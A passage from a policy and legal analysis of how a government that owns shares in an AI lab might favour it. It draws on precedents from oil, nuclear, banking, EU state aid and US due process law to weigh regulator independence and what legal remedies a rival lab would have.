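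The sizes of these effects are not reliable, because the estimate for all countries is far above the estimates for both the weak-check and strong-check groups, and the strong-check group has only 22 companies. The effects could also have arisen without favoritism. Ministers may have held down prices at state-owned companies to please voters, so investors expected those companies to gain most when an agency took over. That expectation would raise the companies' value. It could also explain the difference between countries, if ministers with fewer checks on them had held prices down more.

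Still, the pattern is consistent with Edwards and Waverman's finding that formally independent regulators reduced the advantage of state-owned phone companies. Cambini and Rondi report in *Independence, Investment and Political Interference* that both state-owned and private utilities invested more under independent regulators, but that interference by governments at the political extremes was likely to undermine this gain.

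The United States has features of both groups of countries. Its elections are far from proportional, but Congress and the courts can block a president. Which group it resembles more depends on how much control the president has over the regulator.

### Norway

In 1972 Norway set up a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate directorate to regulate the industry. The company is now called Equinor, and the state owns 67 percent of it. In 2004 the government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the directorate to a new agency, which answered to the labor ministry while the petroleum ministry held the shares.

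The safety record is fairly good. In 1980 a floating platform that housed workers capsized and killed 123 people, and Norway has had no platform disaster on that scale since. In November 2004, gas blew out of a well under Statoil's Snorre A platform. The new agency published a damning report on the company's planning and management, and Statoil later paid a fine of 80 million kroner.

Norway's auditor general was more critical in 2019, finding that the agency was sometimes slow to use its stronger powers and did not always check that companies had fixed the problems it found. One case was Goliat, an Arctic platform that the Italian company Eni ran and in which Statoil had a minority share. That looks more like general leniency than favoritism toward the state's company.

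A separate regulator did not stop the Norwegian government from openly favoring Statoil in other ways. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the government gave Statoil at least half of each new production license, and the foreign partners usually had to pay Statoil's share of the exploration costs. Politicians made those decisions as national policy. An American government could likewise avoid interfering with CAISI's testers and still give OpenAI the best federal land for data centers.

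In 1985 Norwegian politicians also took away much of the company's future oil income, because many of them thought it had become too powerful. A few years later, huge cost overruns at its Mongstad refinery forced out the chief executive and the board. PESD, a Stanford energy research program, calls the real history "messy and political". Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, argue that Norway's success depended on much more than a formula for dividing tasks.

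### Countries that copied Norway

The "Norwegian Model," which development agencies recommended to other oil producers, puts business, policy and regulation in three separate bodies. In *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, Heller and Marcel contrast it with two alternatives, in which either a ministry or the national oil company regulates. For AI, the first resembles testing by the Commerce Department, and the second would be like letting OpenAI test its rivals.

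*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten oil-producing countries and concluded that a country could develop its oil successfully without separating the state's roles as owner and regulator. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and politicians faced real competition. Leaders without serious rivals could often get decent results from a single body, although the arrangement might not survive a change in power.

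Countries with competitive politics and weak institutions had the hardest time with separation. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version of the research, gives Nigeria as the example. No one there could control the whole industry, but the country had too few skilled regulators to make separation work. Even an independent agency has to accept an oil company's figures if it can't check them. The researchers advised such countries to build up skills gradually, and some to keep the functions together until they had those skills.

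These studies measured how well countries developed their oil, not how safely they did it or how fairly they treated foreign competitors. A single body that both owns and regulates could develop oil well and still do badly on safety and fairness. The studies are more useful as a warning about regulators that lack expertise. The United States has capable institutions in general, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs.

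### Two American agencies with conflicting jobs

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated the safety of the rigs. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency's work among three new bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

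The federal government took a percentage of the value of what companies produced offshore, though it owned no shares in BP. Its interest was much like the one it would have in AI if it held equal stakes in every lab. It had a strong reason to keep all the companies drilling but little reason to prefer BP to Shell. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that revenue had become the dominant goal of federal offshore policy.

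The commission also found that the agency badly lacked money, training and experience in petroleum engineering. It had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Successive presidents could have asked for more inspectors, and Congress could have paid for them. Separation alone would not have given the inspectors the skills to judge BP's well design.

Events after the split support that view. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The leasing and safety bureaus also answered to the same assistant secretary, so the reform removed the conflict inside the agency but left it one level higher. The same would happen if Commerce moved the OpenAI shares to another of its offices.

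The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because from 1954 Congress expected it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s its own experts were publicly doubting whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused its leaders of ignoring them. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

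Creating a separate regulator did not end the old agency's habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, where many staff had come from its predecessor. Staff who moved from Commerce to an independent AI agency might likewise keep thinking of the labs as partners.

Congress left most of the government's nuclear weapons plants outside the NRC's authority, which allows a rough comparison with civilian reactors. The Energy Department owned these plants and mostly supervised their safety itself. In June 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. Civilian reactors had problems too, but they didn't cause pollution on the scale of the weapons sites.

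The weapons plants differed in more than ownership. They were also older, worked under military pressure and could keep their problems secret. Secrecy may be the most relevant difference for AI, since the American process for deciding which models need review is classified.

### British banks after 2008

During the financial crisis the British government bought about 80 percent of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and 43 percent of Lloyds. In November 2008 it set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a company owned by the Treasury, to manage the shares at arm's length and eventually sell them. The Financial Services Authority regulated the banks until 2013, when two new regulators replaced it.

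These regulators do not seem to have protected the state's banks. In June 2013 one of them found that five large lenders needed a total of £27.1 billion more capital, including £22.2 billion at RBS and Lloyds. In November 2014 the other fined five banks for failing to stop traders from manipulating currency markets. It fined RBS £217 million and HSBC, in which the government owned no shares, £216 million. The two banks' misconduct may have differed, but a regulator trying to protect the Treasury's investment would be unlikely to have fined RBS more.

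UKFI did less well at keeping politicians away from the banks. Ministers made their views known on bonuses, lending and the size of RBS's investment bank. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards called UKFI a fig leaf for direct government control. Politicians still left regulators fairly free to punish RBS.

Two episodes count against the British system. The first began in October 2008, when the competition authority warned that a merger between Lloyds and HBOS would reduce competition. The business secretary, Peter Mandelson, approved the merger to protect financial stability, after the government had promised to put money into the combined bank. The bank run gave him a good reason, but the case shows how easily a minister can overrule a separate regulator in an emergency.

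In July 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, decided not to renew the contract of Martin Wheatley, who headed one of the new regulators and had a reputation for being hard on banks. Less than three weeks later, the Treasury began selling its RBS shares. Nobody has shown that the two events were connected, and Osborne wanted gentler treatment of the whole industry to keep banks in London. But the minister whose department was about to sell the shares could also replace the head of the regulator that had fined RBS.

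### What the successful regulators had

Formal separation only partly explains these results. The regulators also differed in who could replace their leaders, where they got their money, how much they knew and what they published.

| Regulator | Who can replace its leaders | Money | Technical staff | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's offshore safety agency | The government | State budget, partly recovered from companies | Strong | Inspection and accident reports |
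| Minerals Management Service | The interior secretary | Congress, partly from lease income | Weak | Few |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president | Mostly fees from license holders | Strong | Safety reviews and votes |
| British bank regulators | Mainly the Treasury | Fees from financial firms | Strong, at least after the crisis | A detailed notice with each fine |
| CAISI | The commerce secretary | Congress, through Commerce | Specialists, but few | Few |
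| EU AI Office | The European Commission | EU budget | Specialists, but few | Required for formal decisions |

Regulators apparently did not need secure jobs to act against state-owned companies. British and Norwegian ministers could replace the people who regulated these companies, and those people still imposed or recommended serious penalties. But ministers there had reason to expect political trouble if they dismissed a regulator for punishing a state-owned company. Legal protection against dismissal matters more where a president could fire such a regulator with few political consequences.

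Skilled staff and published reasons look at least as important as separation. The Minerals Management Service had few engineers who could challenge BP, and outsiders saw little of its reasoning. When a regulator publishes a detailed notice with each fine, a rival can compare its own case with the state-owned company's. If company fees fund the regulator, a minister can't restrain it simply by no longer asking parliament for its money. But fees can also make the regulator dependent on the companies, especially if a few labs pay nearly all of them.

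These are only a few well-known cases, and the better regulators tended to have several of these advantages at once, so nobody could tell from the cases which advantage matters most.

### Presidential control in the United States

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. Congress used the same protection for dozens of other commissions. It was meant to let a president choose the members but not threaten them with dismissal afterward.

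President Trump moved to weaken this independence with an executive order on February 18, 2025. He required independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review, made his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff, and told the White House budget director to check whether the agencies' spending fit his policies. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

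The next month he dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections at other commissions are in serious doubt.

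If the government owned part of OpenAI, an FTC commissioner who wanted to block an acquisition by the company would know that the president could dismiss them the same day. The president can probably dismiss NRC commissioners in the same way, so although Congress created the NRC to end a conflict of interest, the agency has lost much of its protection against pressure to favor companies the government partly owns.

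The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the president from removing Lisa Cook, one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow and stresses that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. On either reading, the ruling is unlikely to protect the leaders of a new AI agency from removal, since the agency would have no such history.

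The *Slaughter* decision also makes it harder for a regulator to have both power and independence. In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing rules or suing companies. An AI agency that only ran tests and published the results might have some chance of keeping leaders the president couldn't fire at will. If Congress let the agency block a release, that chance would nearly disappear, even though a president would then have the most reason to influence its decisions.

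CAISI never had this protection from dismissal. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head. A CAISI director might qualify, but the president could still dismiss the director's boss.

The ruling also weakens two of the other proposals. Sanders's bill, introduced 11 days before the ruling, provides for commissioners whom the president could remove only for cause. A court might decide that voting a company's shares is different from regulating it, but the commission would use those votes to block private companies' plans, so the commissioners' protection from removal looks doubtful. A separate board for passive shares would have a similar problem. Even if its members promised to ignore politics, a president might be able to replace them with people who had made no such promise.

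Congress can also require minimum attendance for decisions, supermajority votes, stricter procedures and Senate approval of appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a five-member AI commission could have no more than three members from one party and needed four votes to delay a model, the president's party could not delay an Anthropic model on its own.

But the president could dismiss the two minority members, and the voting rule would then prevent the remaining three from delaying any release. That would protect Anthropic from an unfair delay, but it would also let OpenAI release a dangerous model. If labs needed a license before every release, the same dismissals would leave every lab waiting, because the remaining members couldn't issue one.

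Congress could also have the GAO, which is outside the executive branch, check whether CAISI treats labs fairly. The president appoints the head of the GAO for a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove them. The GAO could not license models, but it could compare how CAISI had treated each lab and report every year, much as Norway's auditor general examined the offshore safety agency. It would need access to classified records and staff who understood the tests. It would find any bias after the fact, perhaps too late for a lab that had already lost customers, but a president could not stop the report by dismissing the auditor.

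### A shareholder in Paris and a regulator in Brussels

In Europe the shareholder and the regulator can belong to different levels of government. The French state holds shares in Mistral, for example, while the EU's AI Office regulates it. A French president who disliked an AI Office investigation of Mistral could not dismiss the office's head, unilaterally cut its budget or order it to investigate OpenAI instead.

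The European Commission has challenged the German government over Deutsche Telekom, in which that government held shares. The nearest American equivalent would be a state regulator, which could be fairly independent of a federal government that held shares in a lab.

The French government and the EU regulator are not fully separate. The AI Office answers to the commissioners, and each member state proposes one of them. The Commission has also treated large countries leniently. When a reporter asked in 2016 why the Commission had given France more leeway on its budget deficit, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied, "because it is France". France had no shares at stake then, but the same deference could help Mistral.

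The Commission also wants Europe to have strong AI companies of its own, and Mistral is the most prominent candidate. The Commission might therefore be lenient toward Mistral even if Bpifrance sold all its shares. American labs would have reason to complain about such leniency.

The separation would also weaken if the Commission itself invested in a frontier lab. It already finances the European Innovation Council Fund, which buys stakes in young technology companies, though the fund is not known to own part of a frontier lab. If the fund bought shares in Mistral, the Commission would have a financial interest in a company it supervises, which is the same problem that exists in the Commerce Department.

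## What the law offers a rival lab

If the European Commission bought shares in Mistral, or the US government took a stake in OpenAI alone, a rival that suspected bias could complain or sue. European law is fairly strict about what governments pay for shares, and American law is strict about judges who profit from their own rulings. Neither directly addresses a regulator whose government owns a small part of one lab.

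### What counts as state aid

EU governments normally may not help particular companies in ways that distort competition. The ban is in Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016), a measure is state aid only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the recipient sells goods or services on a market, as any frontier lab does;
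- the state is responsible for the measure and uses resources it controls;
- the recipient gains an advantage that it could not have got on normal market terms;
- the advantage is selective, so some companies get it and others in a similar position do not;
- the measure threatens to distort competition and affects trade between EU countries.

A government that plans to give aid must normally notify the Commission and wait for approval, which the Commission can grant for purposes such as research. If a government skips this step, a competitor can complain to the Commission or sue in a national court. The Commission can then order the government to recover the aid with interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell in Europe, so either could probably complain about French aid to Mistral.

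The state aid rules bind only EU members. But under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since 2023, the Commission can investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition in the EU. If the US government bought OpenAI shares at an inflated price, Mistral could ask the Commission to examine the purchase.

When a government buys shares, the dispute is usually about whether the company gained an advantage. The Commission applies the market economy operator test by considering whether a private investor of similar size would have made the same investment in normal market conditions. A government can pass most easily by investing at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who put in a significant amount. The Commission accepted a deal in Amsterdam in which two private companies supplied a third of the equity, but rejected one at the Agricultural Bank of Greece,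 where the private share was 10 percent.

Bpifrance would probably pass if it paid the same price as ASML and the other private investors in Mistral's September 2025 round. A government that invests alone can compare its terms with similar private deals or estimate the return it expects. It has to do this before it invests, and it can't use a later profit to justify the investment. By this standard, the rise in Intel's shares since the US government bought them wouldn't prove that it paid a fair price.

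The test also counts only what the state gains as an investor, so France could not justify overpaying for Mistral shares by pointing to jobs, tax revenue or European independence. The Commission might still weigh some of those goals when deciding whether to approve the overpayment as state aid.

### Three French cases

In the early 1990s Stardust Marine, a French pleasure-boat company, grew quickly with loans and guarantees from subsidiaries of the bank Crédit Lyonnais. The state owned about 80 percent of the bank and chose its chairman and two-thirds of its board, according to the European Court of Justice's *France v Commission* (2002). Between 1995 and 1997 another of the bank's subsidiaries put about 450 million francs into Stardust, then sold nearly all of the company for 2 million francs. The European Commission decided that France had given Stardust illegal aid.

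The Court agreed that a state-controlled company's money counts as state resources, because the government can direct how the company uses it. But it annulled the Commission's decision, partly because control alone did not prove that French officials had been involved in the loans. The Commission didn't need proof of an order from a minister, which outsiders could rarely find. It could rely on circumstances, such as how closely officials supervised the company or whether it had to follow government directives. The Commission had also wrongly judged loans from 1992 to 1994 by what it knew about Stardust's finances at the end of 1994.

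If Bpifrance lent money to Mistral on unusually cheap terms, a rival claiming state aid would have to show more than state ownership of the bank. Bpifrance's public mission would help the rival's case, because the European Commission treats a development bank's pursuit of policy goals as a possible sign of state involvement. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI cannot direct the company's money, so if OpenAI sold its services cheaply to a startup the government liked, that would probably not be state aid even under European rules.

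The second case, about the electricity company EDF, comes closest to the conflict of interest at a partly state-owned lab, because the French state was both EDF's owner and its tax collector. In 1997 the state moved 14.119 billion francs into EDF's capital without charging the 41.66 percent corporate tax, which saved the company €888.89 million, according to the European Court of Justice's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2012). France argued that it could have collected the tax and then invested the same amount in EDF, and that the exemption was a shortcut any owner might have taken.

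The Commission replied that a state must not use its public powers to benefit its own investments. In June 2012 the Court rejected this as a blanket rule. The European Law Blog's *The EDF judgment of the CJEU in case C-124/10 P* (2012) explains that even a tax exemption can count as an investment if the state granted it as a shareholder. But if there is doubt, the government must prove that it acted as a shareholder, using objective evidence from before or at the time of the decision, such as the kind of profitability study a private investor would have ordered.

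France eventually lost. In 2015 the Commission again ordered it to recover the money, and EDF repaid €1.383 billion with interest, according to EDF's *Confirmation of the decision by the European Commission on the tax treatment*. In January 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that France had waived a tax rather than made an investment, as EUbusiness reported. The Court of Justice rejected EDF's last appeal that December, 21 years after the tax break, according to Covington's *Application of the private investor test in State aid cases* (2019).

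The European Law Blog warned that a government could claim to be acting as an investor when it had other goals, such as winning an election. The requirement for evidence from the time of the decision makes such a claim harder to support, but a well-advised ministry can order a profitability study before it favors a company.

Some favors would be harder to defend if the state held a small stake in a lab than if it owned the whole lab. Suppose a French authority fined Mistral €15 million and then waived the fine. The Commission would treat the waiver as a use of state resources. If the state owned 5 percent of Mistral, the waiver would add only about €750,000 to the value of its shares, and no sensible investor would give up €15 million for that. But state aid law would not cover a fine waived by the AI Office, because that money would have gone to the EU, not a member state.

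The third case concerned a state loan offered to France Télécom, which was 56 percent state-owned and had net debts of almost €70 billion in mid-2002. That July the French economy minister told a newspaper that the state would do whatever was necessary if the company had trouble raising money. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the state's support as a reason for not cutting the company's debt to junk. In December the state announced a loan of up to €9 billion, but the company never signed the agreement.

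Bouygues, which owned a competing phone company, complained to the Commission, which found in 2004 that the offer was illegal aid. The General Court annulled that decision because it saw no cost to the state that matched the company's benefit. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the benefit and the risk to the state did not have to be the same size (European Court of Justice, *The Court of Justice quashes the judgment of the General Court*, 2013). The announcement had reassured lenders, and the state had taken a real risk because France Télécom could have signed at any time and drawn €9 billion.

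Bouygues still lost in the end. The courts annulled the Commission's decision again because the Commission had misapplied the private investor test, but the Commission then concluded in *Commission Decision (EU) 2018/1616* (2018), more than 15 years after the complaint, that the loan was not aid. Private banks had agreed to underwrite €6 billion of new shares on the same terms as the state's €9 billion, and a prudent majority shareholder might have offered a loan until the shares were ready to sell.

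A government could help a lab it partly owned by promising to support it. If that promise led lenders to charge OpenAI one percentage point less on $50 billion of debt, the company would save $500 million a year, even if the government never paid anything. Under the France Télécom ruling, such a promise could involve state resources if the government backed it with a definite credit line, but a minister's vague assurance would be harder to challenge.

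### A grant converted into shares

Suppose France turns a promised grant into shares in a lab, much as the US government did with Intel. France first promises the lab €400 million for a data center, and the European Commission approves the grant on condition that the lab finishes it by 2029. When the lab falls behind and is about to lose the grant, France drops the condition and pays the €400 million for new shares. Those shares would be worth €300 million at the price private investors paid a month earlier.

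A rival could make a strong complaint:

- A ministry made the decision and paid from its own budget, so the state is responsible and used its resources.
- Only one lab got the offer, so it was selective.
- Labs sell competing services across the EU, so the deal threatens competition and affects trade.
- France paid about €100 million more than a private investor probably would have, and that is the lab's advantage.

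France could respond with a valuation of the shares at €400 million from before the deal, or with evidence that a private investor had paid the same price at the same time. It could not argue that it would have spent the money on the grant anyway, because it promised the grant as a public authority and not as an investor. If its files covered only how to keep the lab in French hands, the Commission might decide that France had not acted as an investor and treat the whole €400 million as aid.

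If the lab had already earned the grant, however, the conversion would give it no new advantage, because it would be giving up shares for money that France already owed it. Intel's deal had elements of both cases, since the company gave up shares for grants it had not yet received, but the government also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants or share in Intel's profits.

Even if the rival won, the lab might repay only the €100 million plus interest, and France could keep its shares. A successful complaint corrects the price the state paid for its stake, but the state still has a reason to favor the lab. OpenAI's offer would be even harder to challenge under these rules, because the government would get the shares for free.

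### Help that costs the state nothing

A government can greatly benefit a company without spending any money. German law once required electricity suppliers to buy renewable power at fixed minimum prices, which helped the producers. In *PreussenElektra* (C-379/98), the Court of Justice ruled in 2001 that this was not state aid, because the money went directly from private suppliers to the producers. The suppliers' lower earnings would reduce tax revenue, but the Court regarded that as an inherent effect of the law.

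*Eventech* (C-518/13) is closer to safety enforcement, because it involved fines. London let black cabs use bus lanes but fined minicabs for driving in them. Eventech, which belonged to the same group as the minicab company Addison Lee, argued that this was aid to black cabs. In 2015 the Court doubted that it was. London had not given up any fines, since black cabs broke no rule by using the lanes. Black cabs and minicabs also did not seem comparable, because only black cabs could pick up people who hailed them in the street, and black cabs had to follow stricter rules.

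Lenient release reviews would probably not count as state aid, for the same reasons. If a national authority cleared a lab's model two months early, the lab might gain €1 billion in business, but the state would not have given up anything the lab owed it. Waiving even a €1 million fine could be aid, because the lab would owe the state that money.

A rival would have a better case if the state gave the lab something it normally charged for, such as time on a public supercomputer. Under the Commission's notice, the state may charge less than it could, provided it has a regulatory reason and treats all companies equally. The state would struggle to justify giving free access only to the lab it partly owned.

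Government purchases can also be state aid, even at market prices. In 1999 the General Court ruled that Spanish authorities had given P&O Ferries an advantage by buying travel vouchers they did not need. A ministry could give Mistral the same kind of advantage by buying thousands of licenses for staff who had no use for them.

A government that favors one company can also break European rules other than those on state aid. Germany's exemption for Deutsche Telekom failed because it conflicted with telecoms directives. But to win on similar grounds, a rival lab would need a similarly specific rule about how governments review AI models.

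### When a company approves its rivals' products

In the 1980s Belgium's state-owned phone company, RTT, ran the public network, sold telephones, and decided which of its competitors' phones people could connect to the network. The retailer GB-Inno-BM sold phones without telling customers that RTT had not approved them, and RTT sued. GB-Inno-BM replied that RTT was approving phones while competing to sell them, according to an Advocate General's opinion on lagen.nu.

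In 1991, in *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (C-18/88), the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not let RTT, which sold phones itself, set the standards for its competitors' phones and check whether they met them. That power gives a company an obvious advantage. RTT objected that nobody had shown it had abused its position, but the Court did not require proof of abuse. Not needing that proof would help a rival lab, which usually can't see how a regulator treated anyone else. The Court also said that companies must be able to challenge a refusal of approval in court.

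The EU has since applied the principle in other cases and in legislation. In *Procureur du Roi v Lagauche and others* (1993), the European Court of Justice objected to rules that banned equipment unless a public company active in the telecoms market had approved it. *Commission Directive 2008/63/EC* (2008) rules out leaving such checks to a competitor. In *Decoster*, another 1993 case, France had put equipment approval and its phone business in two directorates of the same ministry. The Court did not accept that this made the approvals independent. By that standard, moving OpenAI shares from one office of the Commerce Department to another would not be enough to make regulation independent.

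These rulings probably don't apply to a state that is only a minority shareholder. In each case the approver, or the ministry it belonged to, ran a competing business, which a government with a passive stake in a lab would not do. The treaty rule behind *RTT*, now Article 106, covers companies that the state can dominate or to which it has granted special rights. The Court also relied on the ban on abusing a dominant market position, and Mistral does not have one.

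A rival could argue that the Court was worried about the approver's incentives, and that even a small stake creates a bad one. That is a reasonable extension of *RTT*, but no ruling seems to have gone that far. The EU also wrote an explicit rule separating owners from regulators in telecoms, which would have been less useful if the general principle already required that separation.

A lab would have a better argument against the AI Office if the Commission itself bought shares in Mistral. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to act impartially, and they must exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice annulled part of a Commission decision restricting a hormone cream made by the German company August Wolff. The lead expert in the review worked for a national authority that was fighting the company in court over the same product. August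 Wolff did not have to prove that the expert was actually biased.

### American officials with a financial interest

Under the US Constitution, the government must not take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which includes an impartial judge. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who tried Prohibition cases received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for acquitting him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Tumey did not have to prove that the mayor had been unfair, because the money would have tempted an average person in the mayor's position.

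The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) earned nothing extra from convictions, which makes the case more like a government shareholding. But he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court supplied about half of its income. The Supreme Court decided that this was also too great a temptation, even though Ward could have got a new trial before another judge.

Under *Ward*, a government's financial interest can disqualify an official, but the federal government's interest in OpenAI would be much smaller relative to its budget. If OpenAI's value changed by 1 percent, a 5 percent stake would gain or lose less than 0.01 percent of a year's federal spending. A court might take the conflict more seriously if the Commerce Department could keep the proceeds, since its budget is hundreds of times smaller than the whole government's.

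Which official made the decision would also matter. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the Supreme Court let a mayor try cases even though his city shared in the fines, because he had a fixed salary and little control over the city's finances. CAISI's director resembles that mayor. A commerce secretary who managed the OpenAI shares and decided whether Google could release a model would be more like the mayor of Monroeville.

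In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a licensing board was disqualified because its members might have profited from ruling against their competitors. The Alabama Board of Optometry consisted entirely of self-employed optometrists, and it tried to revoke the licenses of optometrists who worked for companies. Nearly half of the state's optometrists were employees, so the board members might have gained many of their customers. Under *Gibson*, a licensing board of OpenAI executives probably could not rule on Anthropic's models. The case is less useful against civil servants, who don't gain personally when Anthropic loses customers.

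Courts tolerate more financial interest in officials who investigate and bring charges than in judges. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a restaurant company challenged fines for breaking child labor rules because the Labor Department office that assessed them could use the money to cover its enforcement costs. The Supreme Court allowed the arrangement. The fines made up less than 1 percent of the office's budget, no official's pay depended on them, and the company could get a hearing before an administrative judge who had no interest in the money. That judge cut the fines from $103,000 to $18,500. The Court left open whether a stronger financial interest could make enforcement unconstitutional.

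CAISI tests models and advises other officials, so a court would probably treat it like the office in *Marshall*. If Congress gave it the power to refuse licenses after a hearing, *Tumey* and *Ward* would become more relevant. But every federal official works for the government that owns the shares, and courts let an official with a conflict decide a case if nobody else can. A rival would have a better chance of moving its case to a department that holds no shares than of disqualifying the whole government.

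### Unexplained differences in treatment

The Administrative Procedure Act lets American courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court applied this standard in 1983, when the insurer State Farm challenged NHTSA for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without a good explanation. Under this standard, an agency must consider the relevant evidence, explain its choice and ignore factors that Congress did not want it to consider.

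The value of the government's shares would presumably be one of those forbidden factors, unless Congress had told the regulator to protect the investment. A law authorizing an OpenAI stake could settle this by forbidding regulators to consider the stake's value. A rival would still need evidence that regulators had considered it.

A rival lab might more easily show that the agency had treated two similar labs differently. In the early 1960s the Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a small Florida radio station's license because the station's owners had helped rig television quiz shows, though it had renewed the licenses of NBC, which broadcast the shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), a federal appeals court sent the case back because the commission had not explained why it treated the two differently. Google could make the same argument if CAISI held back a Google model but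 cleared a similar one from OpenAI.

Courts occasionally reject an agency's stated reason as false. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. In 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that this reason was contrived. Internal records showed he had wanted the question first and looked for a justification afterward. A lab that challenged a classified review might never see records like those.

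### Contracts and mergers

A lab that loses a federal contract can often get a decision faster. It can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to rule, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2019 Amazon lost JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump had interfered because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos.

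In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the JEDI contract because the Pentagon had probably made a technical error in comparing the bids. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, before the court decided whether Trump's hostility had influenced the award. It later divided a replacement among four companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. A rival lab might also find it easier to prove an ordinary mistake than to prove that the government's shares caused it.

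The Pentagon can avoid many of the usual purchasing rules by signing agreements the law calls "other transactions", as it did with OpenAI in 2025. The GAO can review only limited questions about these agreements, such as whether the Pentagon was allowed to use one.

A rival cannot force the FTC to oppose a merger by the lab that the government partly owns, but American antitrust law lets private companies sue to stop one. Anthropic could sue to block an acquisition by OpenAI, for example, but it would have to pay for the case and show that the deal threatened to harm it by reducing competition, not merely by making OpenAI a stronger competitor.

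### Decisions a court may not review

Leniency toward the owned lab is especially hard to challenge in the United States. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. If the government held shares in OpenAI and officials ignored a dangerous fault in an OpenAI model, Anthropic probably couldn't make them investigate it.

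A lab treated harshly could usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act only after a final decision with legal consequences. Release review under the June executive order is voluntary, so a request from CAISI for two more weeks of tests would probably not count as such a decision. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed, so it had no order to challenge. A lab could refuse such a request and wait for a binding order, but it might lose government contracts in the meantime.

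An export control order is binding, but Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A lab would have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The order might also end before a court could rule on it. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and most lawsuits take longer than that.

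Secret testing makes it hard to prove unequal treatment even when a court can hear the case. Google would need to know how CAISI had tested OpenAI's model, but the threshold for review is classified and OpenAI's submissions would contain trade secrets. A judge can examine such records in private, but Google might need some evidence of bias to persuade the judge to look beyond the records of Google's own review, and much of that evidence would be in OpenAI's file.

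Judges are also reluctant to question decisions about national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employment board could not review the merits of a security clearance denial, and courts have since been very cautious about reviewing such denials. Two courts reached opposite results in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the particular law and judges.

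Companies still have some rights in these cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A lab could rely on that ruling if the government ordered it to withdraw a model that customers were already using. It would have a weaker claim if its model were waiting for a voluntary review, because the government would not clearly have taken anything from it.
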